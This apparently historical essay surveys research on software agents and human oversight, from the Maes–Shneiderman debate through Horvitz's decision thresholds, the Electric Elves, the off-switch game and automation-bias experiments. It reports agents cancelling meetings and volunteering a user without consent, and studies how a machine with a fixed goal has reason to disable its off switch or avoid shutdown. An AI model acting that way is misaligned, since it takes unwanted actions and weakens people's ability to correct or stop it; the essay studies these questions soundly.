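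Shneiderman praised Firefly, a service from Maes's company that recommended entertainment by comparing users' tastes. He joked that he couldn't find any agents on its website, only a pleasant direct-manipulation interface. He then conceded "half a point" about software that adapts to its users. Adaptive methods could be useful below the surface, he said, as long as the part the user touched stayed predictable. A car's engine control adjusts to the temperature and fuel mixture, but the driver just presses the pedal.

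The car is a slightly misleading example, because an engine adapts so that the same press of the pedal always has the same effect, while Firefly adapted so that its recommendations would change. Firefly was still predictable in one important way, because users knew it would make suggestions and leave the choice to them. An agent that answers mail is harder to fit into Shneiderman's compromise, because a change in its hidden methods also changes the messages that other people receive.

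Maes thought she and Shneiderman disagreed partly because they studied different problems. His examples had professional users and well-organised data, whereas her users might spend a couple of hours a week on a disorganised web. She proposed combining their approaches in a version of FilmFinder that learned its user's tastes and highlighted promising areas of the display. Eric Horvitz, a researcher who worked on combining the two approaches, later called the choice between them a "false dichotomy" (*Having Lunch Now*, 2025).

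They had little evidence to settle their remaining disagreements. Shneiderman reported that people found information faster with displays like FilmFinder than by typing questions in ordinary language, but the comparison did not include an agent that had learned their tastes. He ended by pleading with researchers to study real users doing real tasks. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people using commercial language-model agents, still treats the right amount of autonomy for such agents as an open question.

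### Lanier's objection

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist best known for early work on virtual reality, had a different complaint. Shneiderman worried about what agents would do to users' control, and Lanier worried about what they would do to users. In *Agents of Alienation* (1995), he called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil" and described how it could diminish people in five steps:

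1. Someone defers to a program because it is supposed to be smart and autonomous.
2. The person starts to think of the program as being like a person.
3. The person then starts to think of himself or herself as being like the program.
4. The person keeps to the categories the program can represent, without realising what has been lost.
5. If the program is an agent with a model of its user, the person unconsciously favours behaviour that fits the model.

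"You change yourself in order to make the agent look smart," he wrote. His example was Apple's Newton, a handheld computer. He thought its owners contorted themselves to take simple notes and favoured tasks that fitted its database.

The third step is the weakest. Lanier called it unavoidable but gave no evidence for it, and plenty of people talk to their cars without coming to think of themselves as machines. But his objection doesn't depend on it. In *My Problem with Agents*, a shorter essay for *Wired*, he argued simply that agents would offer a path of least resistance and that people would drift along it. Many people already arranged their lives to suit the crude databases that calculated their credit ratings. He asked readers to imagine the same influence on their taste in books, surgeons and blind dates.

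This objection applies as much to an agent that only recommends as to one that decides. A music service that never buys anything can still narrow what its listeners think of playing. Leaving the final choice to the user therefore does not answer this objection, though it answers many others.

It also makes an agent's record harder to interpret. If a calendar agent's predictions improve, the agent may have learned the manager's preferences, or the manager may have fallen into the habit of accepting its suggestions. Lanier made a similar point about Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, which he said could not distinguish computers getting smarter from people getting stupider.

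Later research partly supports Lanier. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants behaved differently depending on what the researchers told them about a music recommendation algorithm. People did adapt to the software, as Lanier had predicted, but many did so on purpose, some to help the algorithm and others to hide information from it. He had feared that people would change without noticing, which is much harder to detect in an experiment. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that recommender systems can work against what people want to want, because they rely on uninformative signals from behaviour. But it also argues that these systems can help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are.

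If users could see and edit the profile that an agent kept of them, Lanier wrote, "of course that would satisfy me!" He added that such a program would no longer be an agent, because its user would be in charge of it. By that definition, Malone's mail rules were not agents. Much of the dispute was therefore about the word "agent", and Lanier could have accepted many programs that Maes would have called agents.

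### The newspaper that kept every article

Maes debated Lanier on *Wired*'s website, and she returned to his criticisms in the interview Edge published in January 1998. She accepted that every technology that extends people's abilities also takes some away, as pocket calculators had done with mental arithmetic. She was happy to lose the habit of checking the fridge for milk, but not the habit of browsing the news.

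She responded in her design of the newspaper agent, which highlighted articles without removing the rest. If someone with shares in Apple read every article about the company, the agent would offer to highlight future ones. The reader would not miss one in small print on an inside page, but could still come across something unexpected.

Highlighting guards well against a narrowing selection but answers Lanier less completely. A busy person may read only the highlighted articles, and the agent will then count this as evidence that it chose well.

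The design also requires a collection small enough to show in full. A reader can leaf through a newspaper, but Maes had argued against Shneiderman that nobody could display the whole web. An agent on the web has to leave out nearly everything, and highlighting can protect the reader only within the selection that remains.

Lanier also warned that advertising agencies would study how agents worked and design material to attract them, "like flowers wooing bees", while ordinary people without this knowledge would become invisible. When the Edge interviewer asked about companies that would run agents for their own benefit, Maes pointed to a standard proposed by Firefly and Netscape, which Microsoft had since joined. Under it, users would own their profiles and choose which parts to give each website. This would protect their privacy but would not stop advertisers from learning what agents in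 general tend to pick.

### Norman's conditions for acceptance

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman accepted that agents were coming and asked what would make people comfortable with them. In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (Norman, 1997), he argued that the main difficulties were social. People needed to feel in control, and for this they needed a clear picture of what their agents were doing. He wanted them to be confident that:

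- they could find out what an agent had done for them;
- private matters would stay private;
- the agent would not take expensive or unwanted actions without explicit permission;
- they could trace the sequence of actions and undo any that seemed unwarranted.

Norman expected new users to want a report of everything an agent did. As they came to trust the agent, full reports would annoy them, so he thought they should be able to reduce them to a minimum. But the full record should always be available. He compared this record to a bank statement, which many people like to check each month even though they seldom find a mistake.

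His rule about permission is easier to apply to expensive actions than to unwanted ones. A designer can set a spending limit, but an agent that could reliably tell which actions its user did not want would hardly need to ask. The record matters most for the unwanted actions an agent takes without asking. The comparison with a bank makes these mistakes seem easier to correct than they are, because a bank can return money it took by mistake, but nobody can take back an email sent to a supplier.

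Friedman gives an example of why undoing a program's actions depends on having a record of them. Installation programs on the Macintosh put new files wherever they were needed and sometimes moved or deleted old ones, without telling the user which. This was convenient until something went wrong and the user had no way of knowing what to put back.

Friedman also wanted users to know why an agent had acted. A mail filter may perform very well without showing users its rules for deleting messages. The learning agents of the time could show a similar past case, which helped somewhat, but the user still could not check whether the filter was following the user's own principles. A manager who finds a supplier's message in the deleted folder can restore it from Norman's record, but without knowing why the agent deleted it, the manager can't tell whether the agent will delete the next one.

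## Calculating when to act, ask or wait, 1999 to 2017

Users of Maes's calendar agent set its tell-me and do-it thresholds themselves, guided by little except its past mistakes. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) showed how to calculate such thresholds from what each outcome was worth to the user. Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft Research, used the calculation in Lookout, a program that helped people arrange meetings from their email.

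### How Lookout guessed what its user wanted

When a user opened a message in Outlook, Microsoft's mail and calendar program, Lookout estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or schedule something. It used a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which words go with which category. The initial training set had about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

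If the probability was high enough, Lookout searched the message for a date and time. It worked out the date of "tomorrow" from the day the sender wrote the message, and it recognized phrases such as "grab lunch". It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could correct and save. When it could not identify a particular day and hour, it showed the whole week. Horvitz thought agents should generally do less when they were unsure, because a correct partial result spares the user from undoing mistakes.

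Lookout decided to open the calendar but only recommended the appointment, which the user still had to save. The most harm it could usually do was to interrupt a busy user with an unwanted window.

### The threshold for acting

The user either wants help or doesn't, and the agent either acts or waits, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gave each a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a manager values them as follows, with a third row for asking first:

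| | The manager wants help | The manager doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 1 | 0.2 |
| The agent waits | 0.4 | 1 |
| The agent asks | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Waiting still has some value when the manager wants help, because the manager can open the calendar by hand. If *p* is the probability that the manager wants help, the average values of acting and waiting are:

acting = 1 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p

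waiting = 0.4 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

The two are equal when 1.4p = 0.8, which makes p about 0.57. Horvitz called this threshold p*. Above it the agent should act, and below it the agent should wait. The same algebra works for any four values:

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Compared with waiting, acting here has a harm of 0.8 if the manager doesn't want help (1 − 0.2) and a benefit of 0.6 if the manager does (1 − 0.4). If the harm and benefit are equal, the agent should act when it is more than 50 per cent sure that the manager wants help. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it needs to be 90 per cent sure. This calculation puts a number on Maes's advice to match an agent's autonomy to the harm a mistake would do.

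The threshold changes with the situation. If the manager is concentrating on a speech, an unwanted calendar is more annoying, so its value drops from 0.2 to 0 and p* rises to about 0.63. If the manager is rushing to leave, doing the job by hand is more of a burden. The value of waiting when help is wanted then drops from 0.4 to 0.1, which reduces p* to about 0.47.

### Adding a question

Asking is usually worse than doing the right thing at once, but better than doing the wrong thing. With the values in the table, the average value of asking is 0.7 + 0.2p. The agent should wait when p is below 0.375, where waiting has the highest average value, act when p is above about 0.83, where acting does, and ask in between.

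If the probability that the manager wants help is 0.6, an agent that can only act or wait should act, because acting is worth 0.68 and waiting 0.64. If it can also ask, it should, because asking is worth 0.82. But a question is more disruptive when the manager is on the phone. If that lowers the value of asking to 0.74 when help is wanted and 0.54 when it isn't, asking is never the best choice, and the agent should go back to the single threshold of 0.57.

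Lookout's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that anyone who sets a threshold is implicitly assuming such values. A manager who allows an agent to act only when the probability that the action is wanted is above 0.8, with no option to ask, is treating an unwanted action as four times as harmful as a wanted one is helpful.

The calculation depends on an accurate probability. If Lookout gives a probability of 0.9 to messages for which users want help only 70 per cent of the time, it will act when asking would be better. A classifier trained on equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant messages could easily overestimate, since invitations probably make up less than half of most people's mail. Lookout kept learning from its user's behaviour, which might have corrected the problem, but Horvitz did not report how accurate its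 probabilities were or whether people worked better with it.

He did study when to offer help. People spent more time reading longer messages before they wanted the calendar, until the delay levelled off. Lookout therefore waited longer after the user opened a long message. In one mode, an animated character then asked its question aloud. If the user was too busy to answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Lookout could treat silence as a refusal because nobody else was waiting for the answer.

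### The Electric Elves

Silence did more harm at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. In June 2000, researchers there began running a team of agents called the Electric Elves in their own offices, day and night. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes a system of about fifteen agents, nine of which each represented one person. The researchers named these personal agents Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant.

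Each Friday agent tracked its user through the calendar, computer activity and a GPS device. If the user seemed likely to miss a meeting, the agent sent a message to the user's phone or handheld computer, asking whether to delay the meeting, cancel it or let it go ahead. The agents also faxed lunch orders, so many that the owner of a local Subway restaurant wondered about marketing to computers. They ran auctions to choose speakers for research meetings and checked whether visitors' flights were late.

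The hardest judgment Friday regularly made was whether a user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user could usually answer this more accurately, but might be driving or have no signal while colleagues waited in the meeting room.

The first version used decision trees, as Mitchell's calendar apprentice had. One tree predicted what the user would want, and another predicted whether the user would let Friday decide alone. If the second tree indicated that Friday should ask, Friday asked and then waited indefinitely, while everyone else waited too. The researchers therefore gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday followed the first tree. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, listed some of the results:

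- One Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its user did not answer in time.
- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's own Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

The time limit was a poor remedy because Friday asked about the decisions it had learned not to make alone. When the user didn't answer, it made those decisions anyway, without new information. The repeated delays had a different cause. Each one caused little inconvenience, and Friday didn't account for how much fifty of them would inconvenience the other people at the meeting.

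### Passing control back and forth

An agent with a threshold like Lookout's chooses what to do at one moment. Scerri and colleagues replaced that single choice with a plan that could have several steps. Friday could give the user control of the decision for a while, take it back and decide, or change the arrangements to allow more time, usually by delaying the meeting. For example, it might ask the user, delay the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer came, and decide by itself only if the user still hadn't answered.

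To compare plans, the researchers considered each moment at which someone might make the decision. They took the expected quality of a decision made then, subtracted penalties for keeping everyone waiting and for any delays, and multiplied the result by the probability of an answer at that moment. They estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld computer.

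Some of the values they calculated for a late user were:

| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, delay the meeting, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, active participant away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

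The losses are enormous because they were calculated on the assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. The units are also arbitrary, so only the order of the plans in each row means much. Asking first was clearly worthwhile for a small meeting. It didn't help when a minor participant in a large meeting was hard to reach, and delaying the large meeting made things worse.

Friday should take a decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of having the user decide instead. Delaying the meeting helps most when the user is moderately likely to answer, because the extra time is unnecessary if the user is about to reply and useless if they aren't going to.

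Friday chose its plans with a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for finding the best action in every situation that could arise by looking ahead to each action's possible results. The process covered 2,800 situations for each meeting. In an example from Chalupsky and colleagues, if the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. At the starting time it keeps waiting, and five minutes later it delays the meeting by fifteen minutes. The planner penalized repeated delays more heavily and ruled out a fourth.

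Scerri and colleagues also varied the penalties for rescheduling a meeting and for keeping colleagues waiting. Friday asked the user most often when the penalty for rescheduling was moderate. If it was low, a wrong decision did little harm, and if it was very high, leaving the meeting alone was clearly best. Friday also asked less when the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting was very high, because the user might answer too slowly. It then decided for itself, even though its judgement was worse than the user's. High stakes can therefore be a reason for an agent to act alone, if the harm comes from delay.

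Users could override these calculations with fixed rules. Some rules stopped Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask in certain situations. Like Weld and Etzioni's rule against destroying files, these rules applied no matter how good the forbidden action looked.

### What the Elves achieved

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes themselves. The agents also chose the speaker in five of seven auctions and left the other two, which were unusual, to a person. After the researchers introduced the planning method, none of the four kinds of failure happened again, though Friday sometimes asked a few minutes too early.

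This is better evidence than a simulation because people actually missed meetings. But the users were the researchers' own group, who had built the system and could forgive its mistakes. There was no similar group without agents for comparison, and the old and new versions ran at different times.

The agents affected their users' behaviour too. Some people came to meetings a minute or two early so that Friday would not decide they were late and delay the meeting, the kind of adaptation Lanier had predicted. Others disliked having their location on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later article on what went wrong, returned to these problems of privacy and office manners. The institute also built agents to monitor travel for DARPA, the American defence research agency. Things there "did not go exactly as planned", according to *Beyond the elves* (Knoblock,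 Ambite and colleagues, 2008).

### The off-switch game

Friday's planner treated any answer from a user as correct. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later examined how much an agent's reasons for asking depend on this assumption. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses the concern that a machine might resist being switched off. Even without a survival instinct, a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch if it cannot reach that goal while it is off.

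Their game has two players, a person and a robot, which stands for any machine. The robot has one action in mind and can do one of three things:

- take the action at once, bypassing the person;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off.

The action has a positive or negative value *U* for the person, and switching off has a value of zero. The robot aims to get the best result for the person but is uncertain about *U*. The person knows *U* and allows the action only if *U* is positive.

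If the robot acts at once, the expected result is the average of *U*. If it waits, the person blocks the action whenever *U* is negative, so the expected result is the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero. This can't be lower than the average of *U* or lower than zero, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, because if the person presses it, that is evidence that the action would be a mistake.

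The same reasoning applies to an ordinary approval step. Suppose an agent can place a bulk order for a manager. There is a 70 per cent chance that the order is worth 10 to the company and, because the warehouse may be full, a 30 per cent chance that it loses 20. The agent can place the order at once or ask a reviewer first.

| Arrangement | From good orders | From bad orders | Cost of asking | Average result |
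|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys at once | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.3 × −20 = −6 | 0 | 1 |
| A perfect reviewer decides, at no cost | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| A reviewer passes 70% of bad orders | 7 | 0.7 × −6 = −4.2 | −2 | 0.8 |

A perfect reviewer raises the average from 1 to 7, so that review is worth up to 6. The imperfect reviewer stops three in ten bad orders, but the improvement of 1.8 doesn't make up for the interruption, and the manager would do slightly better to let the agent buy alone. For this interruption to be worthwhile, a reviewer has to catch more than a third of the bad orders, and one prone to automation bias may not. A reviewer who sometimes turned down good orders, which the one in the table never does, would have to catch more of the bad ones.

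An agent with a careless reviewer should not always go ahead without review. If a bad order lost 200 instead of 20, buying at once would lose 53 on average, and using the careless reviewer would lose 37. Review would then be better than buying at once, but not buying at all would be far better than either.

### People who judge badly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the child does not.

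To study less extreme cases, they modelled a person who usually makes the right choice when much is at stake but often errs when the options are nearly equal. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve, its advantage from waiting is:

Δ = σ² × R − |μ| × C

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of *U*, and σ² measures its uncertainty. *R* measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and *C* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. Waiting is better when the first term is larger, which requires the robot to be uncertain and the person's choices to depend on whether the action is good. For the toddler, *R* and the car's uncertainty are both close to zero, so the car should keep driving.

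If the robot is certain it knows what the person wants, it has a reason to wait only if the person never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that uncertainty is necessary for a robot to keep its off switch when the person's judgement is limited.

A robot that is too certain is hard to correct. A designer could make it defer more by making it less certain, but a robot that is too uncertain is ineffective because it cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. In the Berkeley researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what it actually knew, and the loss from too much uncertainty was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

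### Objections to the game

In its simplest form, the result assumes that asking itself takes nothing away from the payoff. If the bulk order had a 99 per cent chance of being good, buying at once would yield 9.7, and asking a perfect reviewer first would yield 9.9. Almost any deduction for asking would exceed the gain of 0.2. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* identifies this assumption and two others, that the person is rational and that the game lasts only one round. ("CIRL" is a framework in which a machine learns what a person wants while trying to help, and a machine is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.) In a longer game, a robot that is switched off can no longer learn or help later, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off.

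The person may also know less than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent about to run code to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer has version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the agent knows only which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
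|---|---|---|
| The computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| The computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks whether to run the code, without giving details, the user does best to say yes only on version 2.0, for an average result of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The agent does better to run the older code without asking, since that code can do little harm, and to ask only about the newer code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So an agent can have a reason not to ask even when the user is perfectly rational and there is no penalty for asking.

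The result changes again if the agent can tell the user which version the code needs. The user can then approve the two combinations that work and reject the others, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. Giving the user more information makes the outcome at least as good on average, but they found cases in which limited communication, or a better-informed user, made the best agent ask less often, leaving fewer decisions with the user.

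Another objection is that the argument relies on the machine having sensible estimates of what people want. If it places high confidence in a wrong estimate, it may not wait. *New paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises a reply by Carey, who wanted machines to obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, it might be enough for one small, carefully checked part of the program to work correctly, even if the program's model of human preferences did not. The fixed rules that the Elves' users imposed were similar, in that they did not depend on Friday's estimates.

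### When obedience costs the person

The off-switch game concerns a machine that proposes an action. But people also give orders, and an order may not be what the person really wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compared a robot that always obeys with one that learns the person's preferences from a series of orders.

Milli and colleagues defined the learning robot's autonomy advantage as the average value of what it does minus the value of following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, because it only does what the person orders. They proved that a learning robot with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does better when the person sometimes makes mistakes, and the best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

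Suppose a manager usually books the cheapest suitable room but sometimes picks an expensive one by accident. After enough bookings, the agent can recognise the mistake and book the cheaper room. In the long run, the ideal agent obeys only the orders that are already the best choice. It can gain more by correcting a person who makes many mistakes, but it learns more slowly from that person because each order is weaker evidence of what they want.

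This advantage can disappear when the robot's model is wrong. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which a person chose among ten actions whose values depended on ten features. A robot whose model lacked some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, the manager's agent might know about the price and size of rooms but nothing about wheelchair access. If the manager picked a more expensive room for a visitor who uses a wheelchair, the agent would mistake the choice for an error and override it.

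Adding irrelevant features did much less damage. The robot became more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than a blindly obedient robot and eventually learned to ignore the extra features. Milli and colleagues therefore advised designers to include too many possible preferences rather than too few, and to make robots err on the side of obedience for now.

They also proposed a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether each order, taken by itself, is consistent with its model. With the learning method they recommended, a robot whose model includes the right features should nearly always agree with a single order, because it has no earlier orders to weigh against it. If the robot often disagrees, it should keep obeying after the trial. In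 the simulations, this made the robot more useful when features were missing and no less useful in the long run when they weren't. The manager's agent would have a chance of noticing its mistake only if someone who needed wheelchair access visited during the trial.

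## What experiments show when software recommends and a person decides

When an agent only recommends, its safety depends on how often people reject its bad advice. In the bulk-order example, asking a reviewer was worthwhile only if the reviewer stopped more than a third of the bad orders. Psychologists and engineers studied this kind of checking for decades before language models, mostly in control rooms and cockpits.

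### Supervising work that one no longer does

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who mainly studied industrial plant operators, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers often automated a plant because they thought its operators were unreliable. The designers then left whatever they could not work out how to automate to the same operators, who usually had to watch the automatic controls and take over when something went wrong.

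Taking over is difficult because skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again, and now has to control a plant where something has already gone wrong. Manual operators sometimes came in up to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an emergency doesn't allow time for that. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have the same skills.

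Watching is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious point is that when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person can't check those decisions by making them again. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". A manager who reads a drafted reply to a supplier is in a better position, because managers know whom they want to meet. But a manager who approves an agent's summary of forty contracts without reading them is in much the same position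 as Bainbridge's operator.

Bainbridge also saw drawbacks in computer advice, because people who follow instructions act more slowly and less smoothly than people who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice at thinking. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made every decision themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their work. Thorough checking can therefore use up the time that advice was supposed to save.

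She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She also thought that if people must check a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if other methods are more efficient.

### Thirty pilots and a route between two storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how people's decisions change as a computer offers more help. They recruited 30 airline pilots, who had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. Each pilot had to reroute four flights around bad weather, using one of three versions of a planning program:

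- In the first version, pilots plotted a new route themselves, one leg at a time, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time.
- In the second, they could also tell the computer how much turbulence and rain to allow, and ask it for the shortest route.
- In the third, the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

Ten pilots used each version. The computer had one important weakness, which was that it treated weather forecasts as certain.

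On the first flight, from Portland, the computer's route passed close to the northern edge of a storm. Most pilots who could get a route from the computer took this one. Most of those who plotted their own stayed farther from the storm. To plot the leg beside the storm, they had to zoom in on the map, where they saw how close the aircraft would come, and some wondered what would happen if the storm moved. Both routes were reasonable, so the computer's help did no harm here.

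The automatic suggestion helped somewhat on the second flight. All ten pilots who received it took the faster northern route. Four of the ten pilots who plotted their own routes went south, where the storm looked smaller, and met headwinds that added about eight minutes to the flight and raised fuel use by about 3 per cent. Three of the pilots who plotted their own routes had never looked at the wind map.

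The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was the main test of whether pilots would reject bad advice. With its strictest settings, the computer routed the aircraft east, between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. The automatic suggestion used the same settings.

| Number of pilots out of 10 who: | Plotted their own route | Could ask for a route | Received a suggestion at once |
|---|---|---|---|
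| Portland: examined more than one route in detail | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Portland: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Cheyenne: examined more than one direction in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Cheyenne: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

With groups of ten, a difference between one pilot and four could easily be chance. How the pilots reached the bad choice is more informative. Nine of the ten who received the suggestion looked at other directions in detail, so they did not accept it blindly. Several worked out a better western route, saw moderate turbulence near the end of it, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then chose the computer's route without examining its dangers as closely. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen.

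Layton and colleagues therefore thought that "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. The computer's suggestion had become the default, the choice left when the pilot found fault with the alternatives. People who plan for themselves also make mistakes. One pilot chose the eastern route without a suggestion from the computer, and another flew so far around the weather that he used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible route needed.

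### Missed events and wrong instructions

A program that recommends can also mislead people by giving no advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computerised monitor during a simulated flight with people who had only their instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

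Eighty undergraduates each completed eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges, on the same screen, were always right.

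The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed only 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did not follow about 35 per cent of the wrong instructions, which is roughly the rate at which asking the reviewer about the bulk order breaks even.

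| | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| The aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment's result as alarming for modern cockpit design. The aid raised their success rate by about 13 percentage points on the many events where it was right and lowered it by about 52 on the few where it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the aid would stop helping overall once it failed on about one event in five. A pilot might set the limit much lower, since this calculation gives a missed engine warning the same weight as a late radio call.

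The students followed the aid even though they believed it was imperfect. On average they thought it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Those who felt the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more mistakes of both kinds. This fits Bainbridge's account of monitoring, but it is only a correlation, and students in a laboratory had nothing to lose if the aircraft got into trouble.

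### Showing the situation or giving a command

An agent can recommend an action or give a person the facts to choose one. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared these approaches in a study of pilots whose aircraft were collecting ice. The right response depends partly on whether the ice is on the wing or the tail, and pilots often can't tell which. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe a survey for the same project in which 93 per cent of 386 regional airline pilots relied mainly on looking for ice, although they can't always see the tail.

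The researchers randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups. One group had a status display that showed where the ice was, another had a command display that recommended a response, and the third had neither. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail, and four with no ice. The displays were right 70 per cent of the time.

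Status and command displays both helped pilots when the information was accurate, but pilots given inaccurate information by either display did worse than pilots with no display. Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command and when the type of icing was unfamiliar, which is also when a pilot most needs advice. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays might be the better choice in high-risk work unless the system was perfectly reliable.

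Giving someone facts instead of an answer is therefore a partial remedy. A pilot who is told there is ice on the tail still has to think about what to do, and may notice that something doesn't fit. But a false fact can also lead to the wrong action, particularly if the pilot can't check it another way. Thinking also takes time, and Bragg and colleagues suggested that a command, even if sometimes wrong, might be better in an emergency such as a stall, when a pilot must react immediately.

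### The point at which help becomes risky

In 2014, human-factors researchers combined 18 experiments, including Sarter and Schroeder's, to see what happens as automation takes over more of a task. They used the four stages of a task that Parasuraman and colleagues had proposed. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by how automated they were and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking by performance. A score of 1 would mean that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell.

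More automation went with better routine performance when the automation worked (an average score of 0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand again (−0.34). It also went with less awareness of what was happening (−0.29). The researchers compared this pattern to felling trees, because a taller tree falls harder.

In experiments, problems seemed most likely to begin when software moved from analysing information to selecting an action. An agent that lists the free hours on Thursday is only presenting information, but one that suggests one reply to a supplier is already selecting an action, even if it never sends anything. This evidence suggests that moving from presenting facts to proposing an action can be risky even though the person still has the final say.

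The results varied a good deal between experiments. In these breakdowns the automation also stopped working, so people knew they had to take over. A language model gives no such signal when it produces a wrong answer in fluent prose. Jamieson and Skraaning had a broader objection: they doubted that anyone could use such data to predict how people would perform in a complex workplace, and preferred to draw design principles from research in those settings.

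### When a person and a program do better together

Besides automation bias, some people show what Dietvorst and colleagues described as algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice after seeing a program make a mistake. Comparing the results of a person advised by a program with those of the person alone and the program alone therefore helps show whether recommending works.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made this comparison across 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, with 370 separate results, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library.

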